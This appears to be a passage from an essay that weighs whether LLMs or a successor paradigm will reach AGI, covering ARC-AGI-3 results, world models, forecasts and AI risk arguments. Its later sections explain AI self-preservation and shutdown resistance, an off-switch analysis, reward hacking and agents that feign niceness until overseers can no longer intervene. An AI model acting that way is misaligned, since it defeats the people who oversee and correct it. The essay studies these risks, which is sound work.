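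On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, which is a very large rise. Many people instead compare Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which is unfair because the 99.9% came from a different harness, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out.

With the Provider Adapter, Astra's score hardly depended on how much it reasoned. Astra had the same parameters in both harnesses, so its lower scores on the Standard harness must be mostly due to what it forgot between turns rather than an inability to work out the games. People who think LLMs need continual learning would expect forgetting to lower scores this much. But for games of this length, OpenAI fixed the problem by keeping better records, without changing how the network learns.

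Astra's play is harder to reconcile with the other arguments. Its notes described each game's objects, rules and planned moves in a compact algebra of its own. In a different harness that let it run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, then added programs for combat and moving guards, and another to check its predictions against what happened. So an LLM-based system can build a usable model of cause and effect, at least for a world this simple. Astra also learned quickly. With the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more exploration than people even after it could finish the games.

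### What the sceptics can still claim

ARC Prize does not call Astra an AGI. The games are small and predictable, and each has a fixed goal, though the player has to discover it. The designers meant people to finish a game within about 20 minutes, so a short record can hold everything that matters. A job lasts for years, and Astra's scores are no evidence that compacted notes would be enough for that.

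By Chollet's definition, an AGI must learn as efficiently as a person, and a sceptic could reasonably measure efficiency in money or computation as well as in actions. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

A stronger objection is that, although keeping the games private prevents a model from memorising solutions, a company could still train its model on thousands of similar games. The foundation calls this "domain-specific overfitting" and tries to discount it. If OpenAI did this, Astra's score would show that companies can add yet another skill through training, and Chollet's distinction between having skills and being good at acquiring them would still hold. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI did this without knowing what it trained Astra on.

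Marcus offered a broader test. According to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada de la AGI*, he estimated three days after the launch that Astra might meet one or two of ten criteria he had drawn up with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. People can use a list like this to check over the years how many criteria remain unmet.

The sceptics' record should make them cautious. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet) revisits a 2024 podcast in which Chollet called LLMs a dead end for AGI and claimed that OpenAI had set the field back by five to ten years. His foundation has since credited reasoning models with some ability to handle truly new problems. The foundation's ARC-AGI-1 benchmark resisted AI for about five years, ARC-AGI-2 for about one year and ARC-AGI-3 for six months. The designers say they will keep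 testing for whatever AI can't yet do, and their next candidates are open-ended innovation and AI that improves itself. These may be much harder, but anyone who expects the next gap to be permanent should explain why it differs from the last three.

### What researchers expect from scaling

In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in 2025, 76% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. The question was about scaling, though people often cite the result as a verdict against LLMs. A respondent could answer "unlikely" while expecting LLMs to become AGI once developers give them better memory, or while expecting developers to abandon LLMs altogether. The answers also don't show when respondents expect AGI to arrive, and they predate any model doing well on ARC-AGI-2 or ARC-AGI-3.

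Genewein and colleagues distinguish "evolutions" of the current paradigm from a "paradigm shift", a distinction that is missing from the survey question. They report a "relatively broad consensus" that today's combination of pretraining, fine-tuning, tools and longer reasoning is insufficient for human-level AGI. But they class most of what they list as missing as evolutions, because many researchers are already working on it with frontier models. These include far larger working memory, continual learning and reliable decisions in interactive environments. A paradigm shift would be something like an entirely new architecture or training procedure, which they think is likely to come after the evolutions reach their limits.

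Genewein and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to think that gradual development of LLMs could make substantial progress toward AGI. AIXI is a mathematical ideal of a general agent, which no computer can run. It considers every hypothesis about the world that a computer could represent, gives simpler ones more weight, updates the weights as it observes, and chooses the actions with the best expected long-run reward. In principle, most of the difficulty in AIXI can be moved into its predictor, and training a large network to reduce its average surprise on very varied data can be seen as roughly approximating that predictor. Developers would then have to add planning. Genewein and colleagues call these arguments neither complete nor conclusive. LeCun or Byrnes could accept all of them and still expect LLMs to fail, because a method that works in the limit may need an impractical amount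 of computation in practice.

Company leaders have sounded more confident, though not always about scaling. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggesting at Astra's launch that people may look back on Astra as the model that brought AGI. Earlier in the year, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, bet that researchers would find a new architecture that improves on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM. Marcus presents this as a retreat in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling to get to AGI*, but in the passage Marcus quotes, Altman predicts a breakthrough without saying that AGI depends on it.

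### Predictive world models

LeCun's own proposal is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). A model that generates video predicts every pixel of the next frame, including details such as the ripples on a pond that nobody could predict. A JEPA model instead compresses what it has seen, $x$, and what comes next, $y$, into short lists of numbers, and learns to predict the second list from the first:

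$$\text{error} = \lVert P(E(x)) - E(y) \rVert^2$$

Here $E$ is the network that compresses and $P$ is the one that predicts. If a cup slides off a table, $E(y)$ can record that the cup is broken on the floor and leave out the pattern of the pieces. The training method has to prevent $E$ from turning everything into the same numbers, because the error would then be zero even though the model had learned nothing. To choose an action, the system predicts the compressed result of each option and picks the action whose result is closest to its goal.

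In the best-known demonstration, which Meta funded, a robot running Meta's V-JEPA 2 model moved particular objects on command without having seen them before. This is an achievement in robotics, but it is far from office or laboratory work, and the publication Transformer reports that planning with world models is still limited to fairly short, specific tasks. LeCun's privately funded startup, AMI Labs, wants to extend the method beyond the physical world, so that a system could break a goal such as entering a new market into steps and predict the effect of each. Google DeepMind is also working on world models, though it has described its own as "massive generative models", the approach that LeCun rejects.

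JEPA would replace text prediction as the main way an AI learns about the world, so we could learn little about it from the scaling laws for LLMs. It still relies on deep neural networks, which puts it close to Byrnes's category D. Developers might also add a JEPA world model to an LLM, using the LLM to set goals and the world model to test plans.

### Learning from experience

In 2025, Sutton and David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, predicted an "era of experience" in which AI would learn mainly from the results of its own actions. Silver has since founded a startup, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue the idea.

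A central method in this tradition is temporal difference learning, which Sutton and Andrew Barto described in the 1980s. The agent keeps an estimate, $V(s)$, of how much reward it can expect from each situation $s$. After each action, it computes how far the outcome differed from that estimate:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the new situation, and $\gamma$, a number no greater than 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. Suppose a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 50%, makes a move, and then estimates it at 70%. With no immediate reward and $\gamma = 1$, $\delta$ is 0.2. The program raises its estimate for the earlier position and becomes more likely to make that move again. It can improve this way without human examples. The brain's dopamine system seems to use the same algorithm, which is one reason to think the method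 could work beyond board games.

DeepMind's AlphaZero, the classic success of learning without human examples, reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself and training on the results. But a game has exact rules and a clear winner, and the program could play millions of games quickly. An agent that tried to start a business with no knowledge of human life might fail for a very long time before it did anything worth rewarding. LLM developers avoid this problem by training the model on human text first.

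Learning from experience can supplement pretraining or replace it, and it already does the first. Genewein and colleagues report that the later stages of training, which often use reinforcement learning on artificial tasks, have begun to match or exceed pretraining in computation. Replacing pretraining would mean using reinforcement learning from the start, and supporters of this approach have not yet shown that it works outside games and similarly closed environments.

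### Symbols and brains

Neurosymbolic systems combine neural networks, which are good at guessing, with explicit programs and rules, which are exact. Marcus has long recommended such hybrids, and Chollet favours a version in which a neural network guides a search for programs.

In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), Case and Danger tested how much the symbolic half can do alone. Their system, AlexNot, contains no neural network. To find short programs that reproduce a puzzle's examples, it repeatedly alters the most promising candidates. It solved 13.33% of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, for $0.000035 each. When Case and Danger combined it with the neural system that had won the 2025 contest with 24%, the combined system scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard, apparently because each part could solve some puzzles that the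 other couldn't.

The low cost is remarkable, but the scores are far below those of frontier LLMs. Case and Danger also gave AlexNot a set of ready-made pattern detectors, so they supplied some of the insight themselves. They don't want the field to return to purely symbolic AI, and they sketch ways for LLMs to turn themselves into hybrids.

LLMs already use symbolic programs to some extent. Astra wrote a maze solver and used it to plan. A model that writes proofs in Lean relies on a symbolic checker. The best entries in the 2025 ARC contest proposed solutions, tested them and revised them in a loop, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*. If Marcus is right that intelligence needs symbols, developers can supply at least some of them as tools without replacing the LLM.

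The brain-like algorithms that Byrnes expects would be a more thorough replacement. Such a system would keep learning throughout its life, and rewards would guide it much as pain and hunger guide an animal. The main evidence for this approach is that the human brain works and needs only a few decades of experience. Nobody has built a general system this way, and since Byrnes doesn't publish his detailed ideas, outsiders can't judge how close anyone is. Astra's success counts somewhat against his claim that LLMs are bad at flexible planning, though he could reply that a 20-minute game requires very little of it.

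## How soon a successor could be found and trained

If LLMs fall short of AGI, the date of AGI's arrival depends on how long people take to find something better and train it. Nobody can calculate when an invention will happen, so forecasters use indirect evidence, such as the gaps between earlier breakthroughs or the amount of computation a brain seems to need.

### The age of the current paradigm

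Scott Alexander's post for Astral Codex Ten relies on Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that something that has lasted for some time will probably last about as long again. His landmarks on the path to LLMs are neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron (an early network with several layers) in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots in 2022 and long reasoning in 2024. He asks how far back AGI would diverge from this path. He thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. LeCun's objections concern LLMs, so if he is right, AGI may require an advance about as large as the transformer. Marcus wants to combine deep learning with something else, which might require an advance as large as deep learning.

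Suppose that a paradigm is $a$ years old, that it will last another $T$ years, and that today is a random moment in its life. The share of its life that has already passed, $a/(a+T)$, is then equally likely to be any fraction between 0 and 1. It follows that the chance of a successor within $t$ years is

$$P(T \le t) = \frac{t}{a+t}$$

Alexander gives only his results, which fit this formula. The chance reaches 25% when $t = a/3$ and 50% when $t = a$.

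| Chance that the next advance has arrived | As large as the transformer ($a = 9$) | As large as deep learning ($a = 16$) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 years | 5.3 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 16 years |
| 75% | 27 years | 48 years |
| 90% | 81 years | 144 years |

Alexander's main point is that people who expect LLMs to become AGI also think it will take about three to five years. So someone who is sure that AGI needs a new paradigm should still give AGI a 25% chance of arriving by about 2030. But the same formula gives a 25% chance that nothing as important as the transformer arrives before 2053.

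The answer also depends heavily on which past advance we start from. The 25% mark comes in eight months if AGI needs only an advance as large as long reasoning, which is two years old, but in almost 20 years if it needs one as large as the multi-layer perceptron, which is 59 years old. Alexander's appeal to the brain is a good reason to expect neural networks, but he admits that deep learning "isn't exactly analogous to the brain". Byrnes expects a learning algorithm very different from the one behind LLMs, and it isn't clear which past advance to compare that with.

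The formula's past performance is mixed. In 1990, when the multi-layer perceptron was 23 years old, it would have given a 47% chance of an equally large advance by 2010, when Alexander says modern deep learning began. In 2020, when the transformer was three years old, it would have given a 67% chance of an equally large advance by 2026. None has come, unless one counts long reasoning. Two cases are too few to show whether the formula works, but the second suggests that it overestimates the chance of another large advance when a paradigm is young.

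A more serious problem is that an advance as large as the transformer need not produce AGI. Deep learning was also an enormous advance, and the sceptics think neither was enough. If one such advance in three were enough, the chance that the next one arrives within three years and produces AGI would be 8%, and it would take 27 years to reach 25%. One in three is only a guess, and later advances would add to that chance. But anyone who uses Alexander's figures as dates for AGI is assuming that the next big advance will be the last one needed.

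Alexander does answer two other doubts. One is that the easy discoveries may be gone. He replies that fields usually attract more researchers as their problems get harder, which keeps the time between advances roughly constant, and that the number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast. The other is that the transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT. He says most of that time went into scaling up, and that a company that liked a new idea in 2030 could quickly give it a very large training run.

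He also expects companies to avoid risky new paradigms for as long as LLMs keep improving with scale. If LLMs stop improving, he predicts "a few months of confusion" while companies try the alternatives they already have, after which scaling resumes where it stopped. This prediction is optimistic because it requires one of those alternatives to work, and none has yet shown general ability. A stall could also drive away the investors who fund the researchers, and Alexander's reply about easy discoveries depends on the number of researchers continuing to grow.

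### Enough computation for a human lifetime

Researchers can now afford to run experiments that use as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime. In the discussion under Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), one commenter estimated that amount at roughly $3\times10^{23}$ operations, and the cost of a training run that size at about $200,000, falling to around $30,000 within five years. If AGI becomes possible to find once people can try many designs at this scale, the search has only just become practical. The commenter thought this argument alone could justify at most about a 25% chance of AGI within ten years.

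The lifetime figure is very uncertain. Alexander's *Biological Anchors* explains that the analyst Joe Carlsmith estimated the brain performs between $10^{13}$ and $10^{17}$ operations per second, partly because most experts gave figures in that range. *On AI and Compute* discusses an older proposal to treat 18 years of a brain's computation as a milestone for AI. Eighteen years is about $5.7\times10^{8}$ seconds, so Carlsmith's range gives $5.7\times10^{21}$ to $5.7\times10^{25}$ operations. At the commenter's price, a run would cost between $3,800 and $38 million. Even the largest run would use about a ninth of the computation that went into Grok 4.

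AI systems may also need far more experience than people do. *On AI and Compute* points out that a person would need about 300 years to play as many games as DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero played before it beat its predecessor. But even a system that needed a thousand times the commenter's estimate would take $3\times10^{26}$ operations, fewer than xAI used for Grok 4, and would cost about $200 million.

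The largest AI companies probably already have enough chips to train a system that learns even remotely as efficiently as a person, but they don't have the learning algorithm. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce the one a child is born with, and the lifetime estimate leaves out that search. Plentiful computation lets researchers test their ideas sooner, but we still don't know how many ideas they will have to test.

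### Byrnes's case for a sudden arrival

Byrnes goes much further in *Foom & Doom 1*, guessing that about one consumer gaming chip will be enough to train human-level AGI from scratch and to run it at human speed. He expects the training to take a thousandth of the computation used to train the largest LLMs of 2022. GPT-4 took about $2\times10^{25}$ operations, and a thousandth of that is $2\times10^{22}$, or $13,000 at the commenter's price. Byrnes thinks researchers would in practice use something like ten of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips and finish in a couple of weeks. This roughly matches his estimate of the computation, since ten H100s at full speed would perform $2\times10^{22}$ operations in a little over three weeks.

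He also thinks that once such a system does anything impressive, people will need only 0 to 30 person-years of further research to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He estimates that this could take as long as two years or happen within a single training run. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which getting LLMs from that point to superintelligence takes millions of person-years of research, most of it done by AI. He expects the new paradigm to arrive in "probably 5 to 25 years".

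Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. The cortex, its outer layer, consists of some 100 million similar units with about six layers each. He regards it as a single, largely uniform learning algorithm that starts out knowing nothing. The design has to be simple enough to fit in the genome, and it changed little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with this design invented farming, computers and rockets, none of which were useful on the savannah. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that LLMs lack, and that companies make up for its absence with enormous amounts of computation and engineering.

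The brain is proof that such learning is possible, but the algorithm may still be too complicated for a small team to find, because a short set of instructions can produce something very complicated as a body grows. Some readers of the post also thought that the cortex does much the same thing as a transformer, and that people's advantage comes from other parts of the brain. If so, developers might reach AGI by adding similar components to an LLM, which would look much more like ordinary progress.

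People often object that if such a powerful method existed, somebody would have found it by now. Byrnes concedes that very profitable inventions rarely appear many years after they become possible. His exceptions include Bitcoin and wheeled suitcases, but the suitcase comparison is weak because that industry never spent billions of dollars looking for the idea. His comparison with the Riemann hypothesis is better. This conjecture about prime numbers remains unproved despite a million-dollar prize, and mathematicians often struggle for decades to find a proof that looks elegant afterwards.

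One commenter doubted that anyone would find a much better paradigm in the next five or ten years, because neuroscience is an old field and still hasn't found the brain's core algorithm, if it has one. This person would be relieved if LLMs fizzled. Byrnes agrees that neuroscience hasn't found the algorithm. He says that dozens of theories of the cortex's layers all disagree, and that the simulations based on them are toys. But he expects decades of neuroscience to become useful all at once when somebody gets the broad outline right, because some 100,000 detailed papers would help fill in the rest. His argument suggests that the last stage could go quickly, but gives little reason to expect the breakthrough within 25 years.

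Byrnes defends his estimate of 5 to 25 years mostly by comparison. It took five years to get from the first LLMs in 2018 to GPT-4, and deep learning was still a marginal field in 2012. Those five years included building huge data centres and training a large pool of experts, which the next paradigm could reuse. But these comparisons start when the central idea already existed. The multi-layer perceptron was around for more than four decades before its breakthrough. The right idea about the brain may also exist already but not yet have had its breakthrough, or nobody may have had the idea yet. Byrnes acknowledges that it could take longer than 25 years.

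### Whether a new paradigm would start weak

A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* raises a different objection, that people will build a bad version of the new paradigm before a good one. Early versions might need a thousand times as much computation as a brain to match a human expert. Developers would run them on large clusters and probably combine them with LLMs, because a hybrid would be useful sooner. By this account, somebody would use a big cluster to automate much of AI research at least a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip.

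Byrnes replies that the old pattern came from imitation. LLMs become useful quickly by learning to write as people do, but are then hard to improve much beyond existing human knowledge. A brain-like system would have to work everything out for itself, as AlphaZero did in chess and Go, so most of the difficulty would come before it was useful. Once it reached human level, more artificial neurons, faster chips and copies that share what they learn would take it well past people. He challenges anyone who expects a slow transition to name the bottleneck that would let a system become impressive but keep it below superintelligence despite hundreds of person-years of work.

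The critic argues that matching the brain's computational efficiency would take many separate improvements, just as LLMs did, even though a 30-page guide could explain how LLMs work. The critic also questions the AlphaZero comparison. Computers took many years to pass through the range of human skill at chess and Go, and some of the systems that did so learned partly from human games. For AlphaZero itself, the critic estimates that going from the level of a skilled amateur to far above the best human would take 30 to 300 times as much computation.

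A team with one gaming chip would struggle to get 300 times as much computing power, but an AI company could do it in an afternoon by assigning more of its chips to the project. The critic accepts that scaling could be fast if the data centres built for LLMs were still available. So the gradual route is slow only if better algorithms are hard to find or the first version already uses most of the existing chips. I expect a weak version to come first, as it has with nearly every technology, but existing chips could make that stage much shorter than it was for LLMs.

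### AI systems that do AI research

AI could shorten the wait by doing some of the research. Economists model this with an equation that goes back to Charles Jones's work on innovation in 1995, which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply to AI. In a simple form, it is

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,A^{-b}R^{k}$$

Here $A$ is the efficiency of the best algorithms, so the left side is its growth rate. $R$ is the amount of research effort, $c$ is a constant, $b$ sets how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve, and $k$ sets how much extra effort helps. If effort stays fixed and $b = 1$, the growth rate halves every time efficiency doubles.

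Now suppose that AI does all the research, and that research effort rises in proportion to $A$ because better algorithms get more AI work out of the same chips. The growth rate is then proportional to $A^{k-b}$. If $k$ exceeds $b$, every improvement makes the next one come faster. With $k = 1.5$ and $b = 1$, if the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months, the second takes 8.5 and the third takes 6. Mathematically, infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months. With $k = 0.5$ and $b$ still 1, the first three doublings take 12, 17 and 24 months, so progress slows even though AI does all the research.

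When progress is steady, the ratio $k/b$ equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at leading companies has grown two- to threefold a year and the stock of AI chips 3.3-fold. If research effort and efficiency both grow about threefold a year, $k/b$ is about 1. If efficiency instead grows tenfold, which is Epoch AI's guess, $k/b$ is about 2.1. We therefore can't tell from the published estimates whether a fully automated loop would accelerate or slow down.

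A shortage of computation could also block the loop. Research needs experiments as well as thinking, and if neither can replace the other, more thinking soon stops helping. Let $L$ be the thinking done by people and AI, and $E$ the computation available for experiments, each equal to 1 today. If they combine as

$$R = \frac{2LE}{L+E}$$

then a thousandfold increase in thinking doesn't quite double research effort. If they combine as $R = \sqrt{LE}$, which allows thinking to replace experiments more easily, the same increase multiplies it by 32. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out which kind of formula is closer to the truth, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both of them, call the result inconclusive.

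Experiments take most of the computation. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. AI might learn to choose experiments better and get more out of each, but nobody has measured by how much.

Ord points out that simple models leave out one limit, which is how long each trip around the loop takes. Efficiency can reach infinity in a finite time only if that time shrinks rapidly towards zero. In the example with $k = 1.5$, the twentieth doubling would have to take 12 hours, including any training and testing. Growth could still be faster than exponential without becoming infinite. Genewein and colleagues expect practical limits to slow such growth eventually, producing an S-shaped curve, but say nobody knows when.

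### How strong the loop was in 2026

AI companies have started to publish measurements of how much AI contributes to their own work. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged in May. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Humans still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26% figure. A company can also merge far more code without making discoveries any faster.

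OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", a system able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

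Cunningham and colleagues calculated how much a better model would have to help research for progress to accelerate without any growth in staff or computation. They put the threshold at a 15% gain in research productivity for each point on Epoch's Capabilities Index. From reported gains among AI engineers, they estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. The index has lately risen about 15 points a year. At that rate, gains of 15% per point would make research about eight times as productive after a year, while gains of 9% would make it less than four times as productive.

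By this estimate, the loop would have to become about 1.7 times as strong to sustain an acceleration. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026), a technology writer known for early and accurate forecasts about solar power, uses the same economic model and puts the shortfall at a factor of five to ten. Such different answers from one model suggest that the inputs are still too poor to support either. The loop is too weak for now in both estimates, though Cunningham and colleagues see evidence that it is getting stronger. Naam adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be making the same mistake. In a July note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham called their calibration "very loose" and wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

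A loop below the threshold can still bring a successor sooner, because companies keep adding staff and chips from outside. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a similar distinction with a "reproduction number", like the one epidemiologists use for infections. If the number is above 1, each improvement leads to more improvement in the next generation of AI, while below 1 the effect fades. Progress can be fast with a number below 1, and a number above 1 may take time to produce a visible acceleration, so we can't infer from the speed of progress whether the number is above or below 1.

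AI's effect on the search for a successor depends as much on the kind of research it speeds up as on the amount. Cunningham and colleagues expect the biggest gains where results are easy to check, such as making an existing model run faster, and smaller gains in designing new architectures. Gains of the first kind may also run out quickly. Software that already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, for example, can become at most twice as fast. Byrnes expects LLMs to help find the next paradigm only in the way that search engines and programming tools do. Anyone who thinks LLMs lack an ability essential to original research should expect the same.

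Some new architectures can be tested with little compute. The original transformer was trained on 8 chips in 12 hours, and a data centre with 100,000 chips could repeat that run 25,000 times a day. AI agents that can write and run such experiments already exist, even if most of their ideas are poor. If the next paradigm beats LLM methods in small tests, as the transformer beat its rivals, a large automated search might find it within a few years. If its advantage appears only in very large runs or after months of learning, each test will take a lot of compute or time, and AI agents will have to wait for the results just as human researchers do.

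## Whether other kinds of AGI would be more dangerous or less

If LLMs stall and something else becomes AGI, the risk remains only if the danger comes from AGI in general and not from some peculiarity of LLMs. The general argument for danger is older than ChatGPT and does not depend on language models. It goes roughly like this:

1. People can build machines that plan better than people do.
2. Such a machine could have almost any goal.
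3. Most long-term goals give a machine reasons to stay switched on, keep its goal and acquire resources.
4. Nobody knows how to give a machine exactly the goal its makers intend.
5. A machine with the wrong goal could get its way even if people resisted.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues that a mind's intelligence and its goals are independent, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out how to reach an end, and a mind could use this skill for an end as odd as counting the grains of sand on an island. He argues that even if some moral truths would motivate anyone who fully understood them, a machine could plan extremely well without understanding them. The thesis does not depend on a machine's architecture, but it concerns only which minds are possible. The goals a machine would actually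 have depend on how people build it.

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that sufficiently advanced systems "of any design" will have certain drives, including to protect themselves, acquire resources and prevent changes to their goals, unless someone deliberately counteracts them. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because people can do something without feeling an urge to, as when they file tax returns to stay out of trouble. Similarly, a machine needs no survival instinct to resist being switched off. It only has to recognize that it is more likely to reach its goal if it keeps running.

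Omohundro's argument applies to systems that have a lasting goal and choose actions to advance it, so "of any design" is too strong. A program that answers a question and stops gains nothing by surviving. Bostrom also lists exceptions among goal-seeking agents, such as one that changes its own goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, is mainly concerned about the difficulty of specifying goals. In an essay for BBVA OpenMind, he compares AI developers to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. Elsewhere he argues that fixed objectives will become less and less workable in the real world because people can't specify them completely and correctly. This problem is worst for a machine that optimises a written objective. An LLM learns most of its behaviour from human text without anyone writing an objective for that behaviour,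 though this also means nobody chose exactly which habits it learned.

Russell would make the machine unsure of its objective. In slides that the Future of Life Institute (2019) published, he models a robot that can act, switch itself off, or wait for a person to approve or stop the action. Let $U$ be the action's value to the person, who knows it, while the robot can only estimate it. The robot does at least as well by waiting, because

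$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \ge \max(\mathbb{E}[U],0)$$

The left side is the average result if the person stops every harmful action, and the right side is the best average result the robot can expect if it decides alone. If the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that $U$ is +10 and a 40% chance that it is −10, then on average acting is worth 2 and waiting is worth 6.

But this assumes that the person never makes a mistake. If the person chooses wrongly 5% of the time, waiting for their decision helps the robot in this example only while it is less than 95% sure that the action is good. A machine that became confident in a wrong objective could therefore have the same reason to disable its off-switch as a machine given a fixed objective from the start. Russell's model doesn't assume that the machine uses neural networks, so the remedy and its weakness apply to both LLMs and their successors.

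### Motives from imitation and motives from reward

Byrnes expects the successor to be much more dangerous than LLMs, mainly because of where its motives would come from. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he says that when a current LLM does something competent, 99% of the explanation is that a person would have written something similar. Pretraining turns observations directly into behaviour, since a model that predicts the letter "a" in some context will also write "a" there. People, by contrast, imitate each other only when they want to. They may take up skateboarding because someone they admire does it, or avoid it because someone they despise does.

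A brain-like system would get its motives from reward, and watching people would not by itself make it behave like them. In Byrnes's example, a system that sees a man queue for ice cream learns what he wants and how queues work, but doesn't come to care about him or about waiting its turn. Byrnes argues that by default it would treat people as one more complicated mechanism to exploit, and would pretend to be kind only as long as that was useful.

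Bostrom had also suggested that a detailed emulation of a human brain might inherit human motives, though copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. Human text is a much looser template than a brain, so human-like behaviour is weaker evidence of human-like motives in an LLM than in an emulation. It is still some evidence, which a system that learned from reward alone would not provide.

Byrnes's figure of 99% comes from a partly made-up example in which a model has to write a difficult proof. Its chance of success is $10^{-50}$ before training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after training on ratings and 30% after reinforcement learning on checkable problems. On a logarithmic scale, pretraining accounts for 95% of this improvement, a share that depends heavily on the tiny starting chance. A user would probably care more about the thirtyfold gain from the last stage. So even if Byrnes is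 right that most of an LLM's behaviour comes from imitation, the rest could be what makes it capable enough to be dangerous.

Byrnes grants that the apparent niceness of LLMs is real evidence about them, but he expects that evidence to weaken. Suppose that 38% of a pretrained model's behaviour is sincerely nice, 2% is nice only until betrayal becomes worthwhile, and 60% is grumpy or incoherent. Training on ratings can remove the grumpy and incoherent part, so that 95% of the remaining behaviour is sincerely nice and 5% is falsely nice. It can't improve that ratio, because raters can't tell the two apart. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks then rewards whatever succeeds, and Byrnes expects this to increase the false share.

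Byrnes's *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) extends the argument to future LLMs. He thinks a system can do impressive things in only two practical ways, by imitating people or by searching for actions that achieve a goal. He argues that imitation can't take a system far beyond human knowledge. He concludes that either LLMs never reach artificial superintelligence (ASI) and another kind of AI does, or developers make LLMs rely on such search much more than they do now. In both cases, he expects the ASI to be ruthless by default.

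One commenter replies that an LLM might keep the human-like goals it learned from text as it became better at pursuing outcomes. A good enough imitation of human inventors might also invent things itself. Byrnes answers by imagining millions of LLMs sealed in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. To make progress, they would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep. He argues that the results of that selection would gradually replace what they had learned from people.

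This is more convincing for the distant future than for the first years of AGI. An early LLM-based AGI might still get most of its motives from human text, and people could use that time to work on safety. Byrnes's account also has to fit the new mathematical results from LLM-based systems. If reinforcement learning took these systems beyond what they learned from human writing, they already search for outcomes to some extent, apparently without becoming thoroughly ruthless. But a system working on a proof has little to gain from betraying anyone, so these results are a weak test of his prediction.

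The essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* rejects the idea that reinforcement learning produces systems that seek reward. It argues that reward shapes a system during training, but the finished system need not pursue it. Byrnes agrees that desires can differ from reward, since many people refuse an addictive drug that their brains would find very rewarding. He expects such differences to make matters worse in general, but they also make it harder to predict what a reward-trained system would want, including whether it would be ruthless.

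### The reward plan for an era of experience

Silver and Sutton have proposed a way to control agents that learn from experience, which Byrnes quotes and criticises in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). A neural network would choose real-world measurements to serve as the reward, depending on the user's goal. For "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and for "help me learn Spanish" it might use exam results. The choice of measurements would change over time according to how satisfied the user was.

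Byrnes replies that a powerful agent could score well on any of these measures without giving the user what they want. It could attach the step counter to a paint shaker, drug the user to lengthen their sleep, or bribe the examiner. If the reward depends on the user's satisfaction, the agent could force the user to report being satisfied. A network that chooses among a hundred such measures doesn't help if every combination can be exploited. Silver has said that he doesn't claim to have the answers and that getting this right will take an enormous amount of research.

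Weak agents already exploit badly chosen rewards. One learned to pause a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing, and another drove a racing boat in circles to collect points. Developers fixed such problems by changing the reward and training again. Byrnes expects this method to keep working, and to keep making money, until an agent can anticipate the fix. An agent that knew its developers would retrain it for misbehaving could behave well until they could no longer stop it.

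The examples from games are good evidence that people write flawed rewards, but much weaker evidence that a capable agent would hide its intentions, because none of the agents in those games could hide theirs. One commenter on Byrnes's reply suggested that developers may have to solve reward hacking before they can build extremely capable agents, since an agent that cheats on every task never learns to do the task. Solving it would give developers some of the tools they need for safety. But those tools would help only with cheating that developers can detect, and Byrnes is most worried about failures they can't detect.

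### Building kindness into a brain-like system

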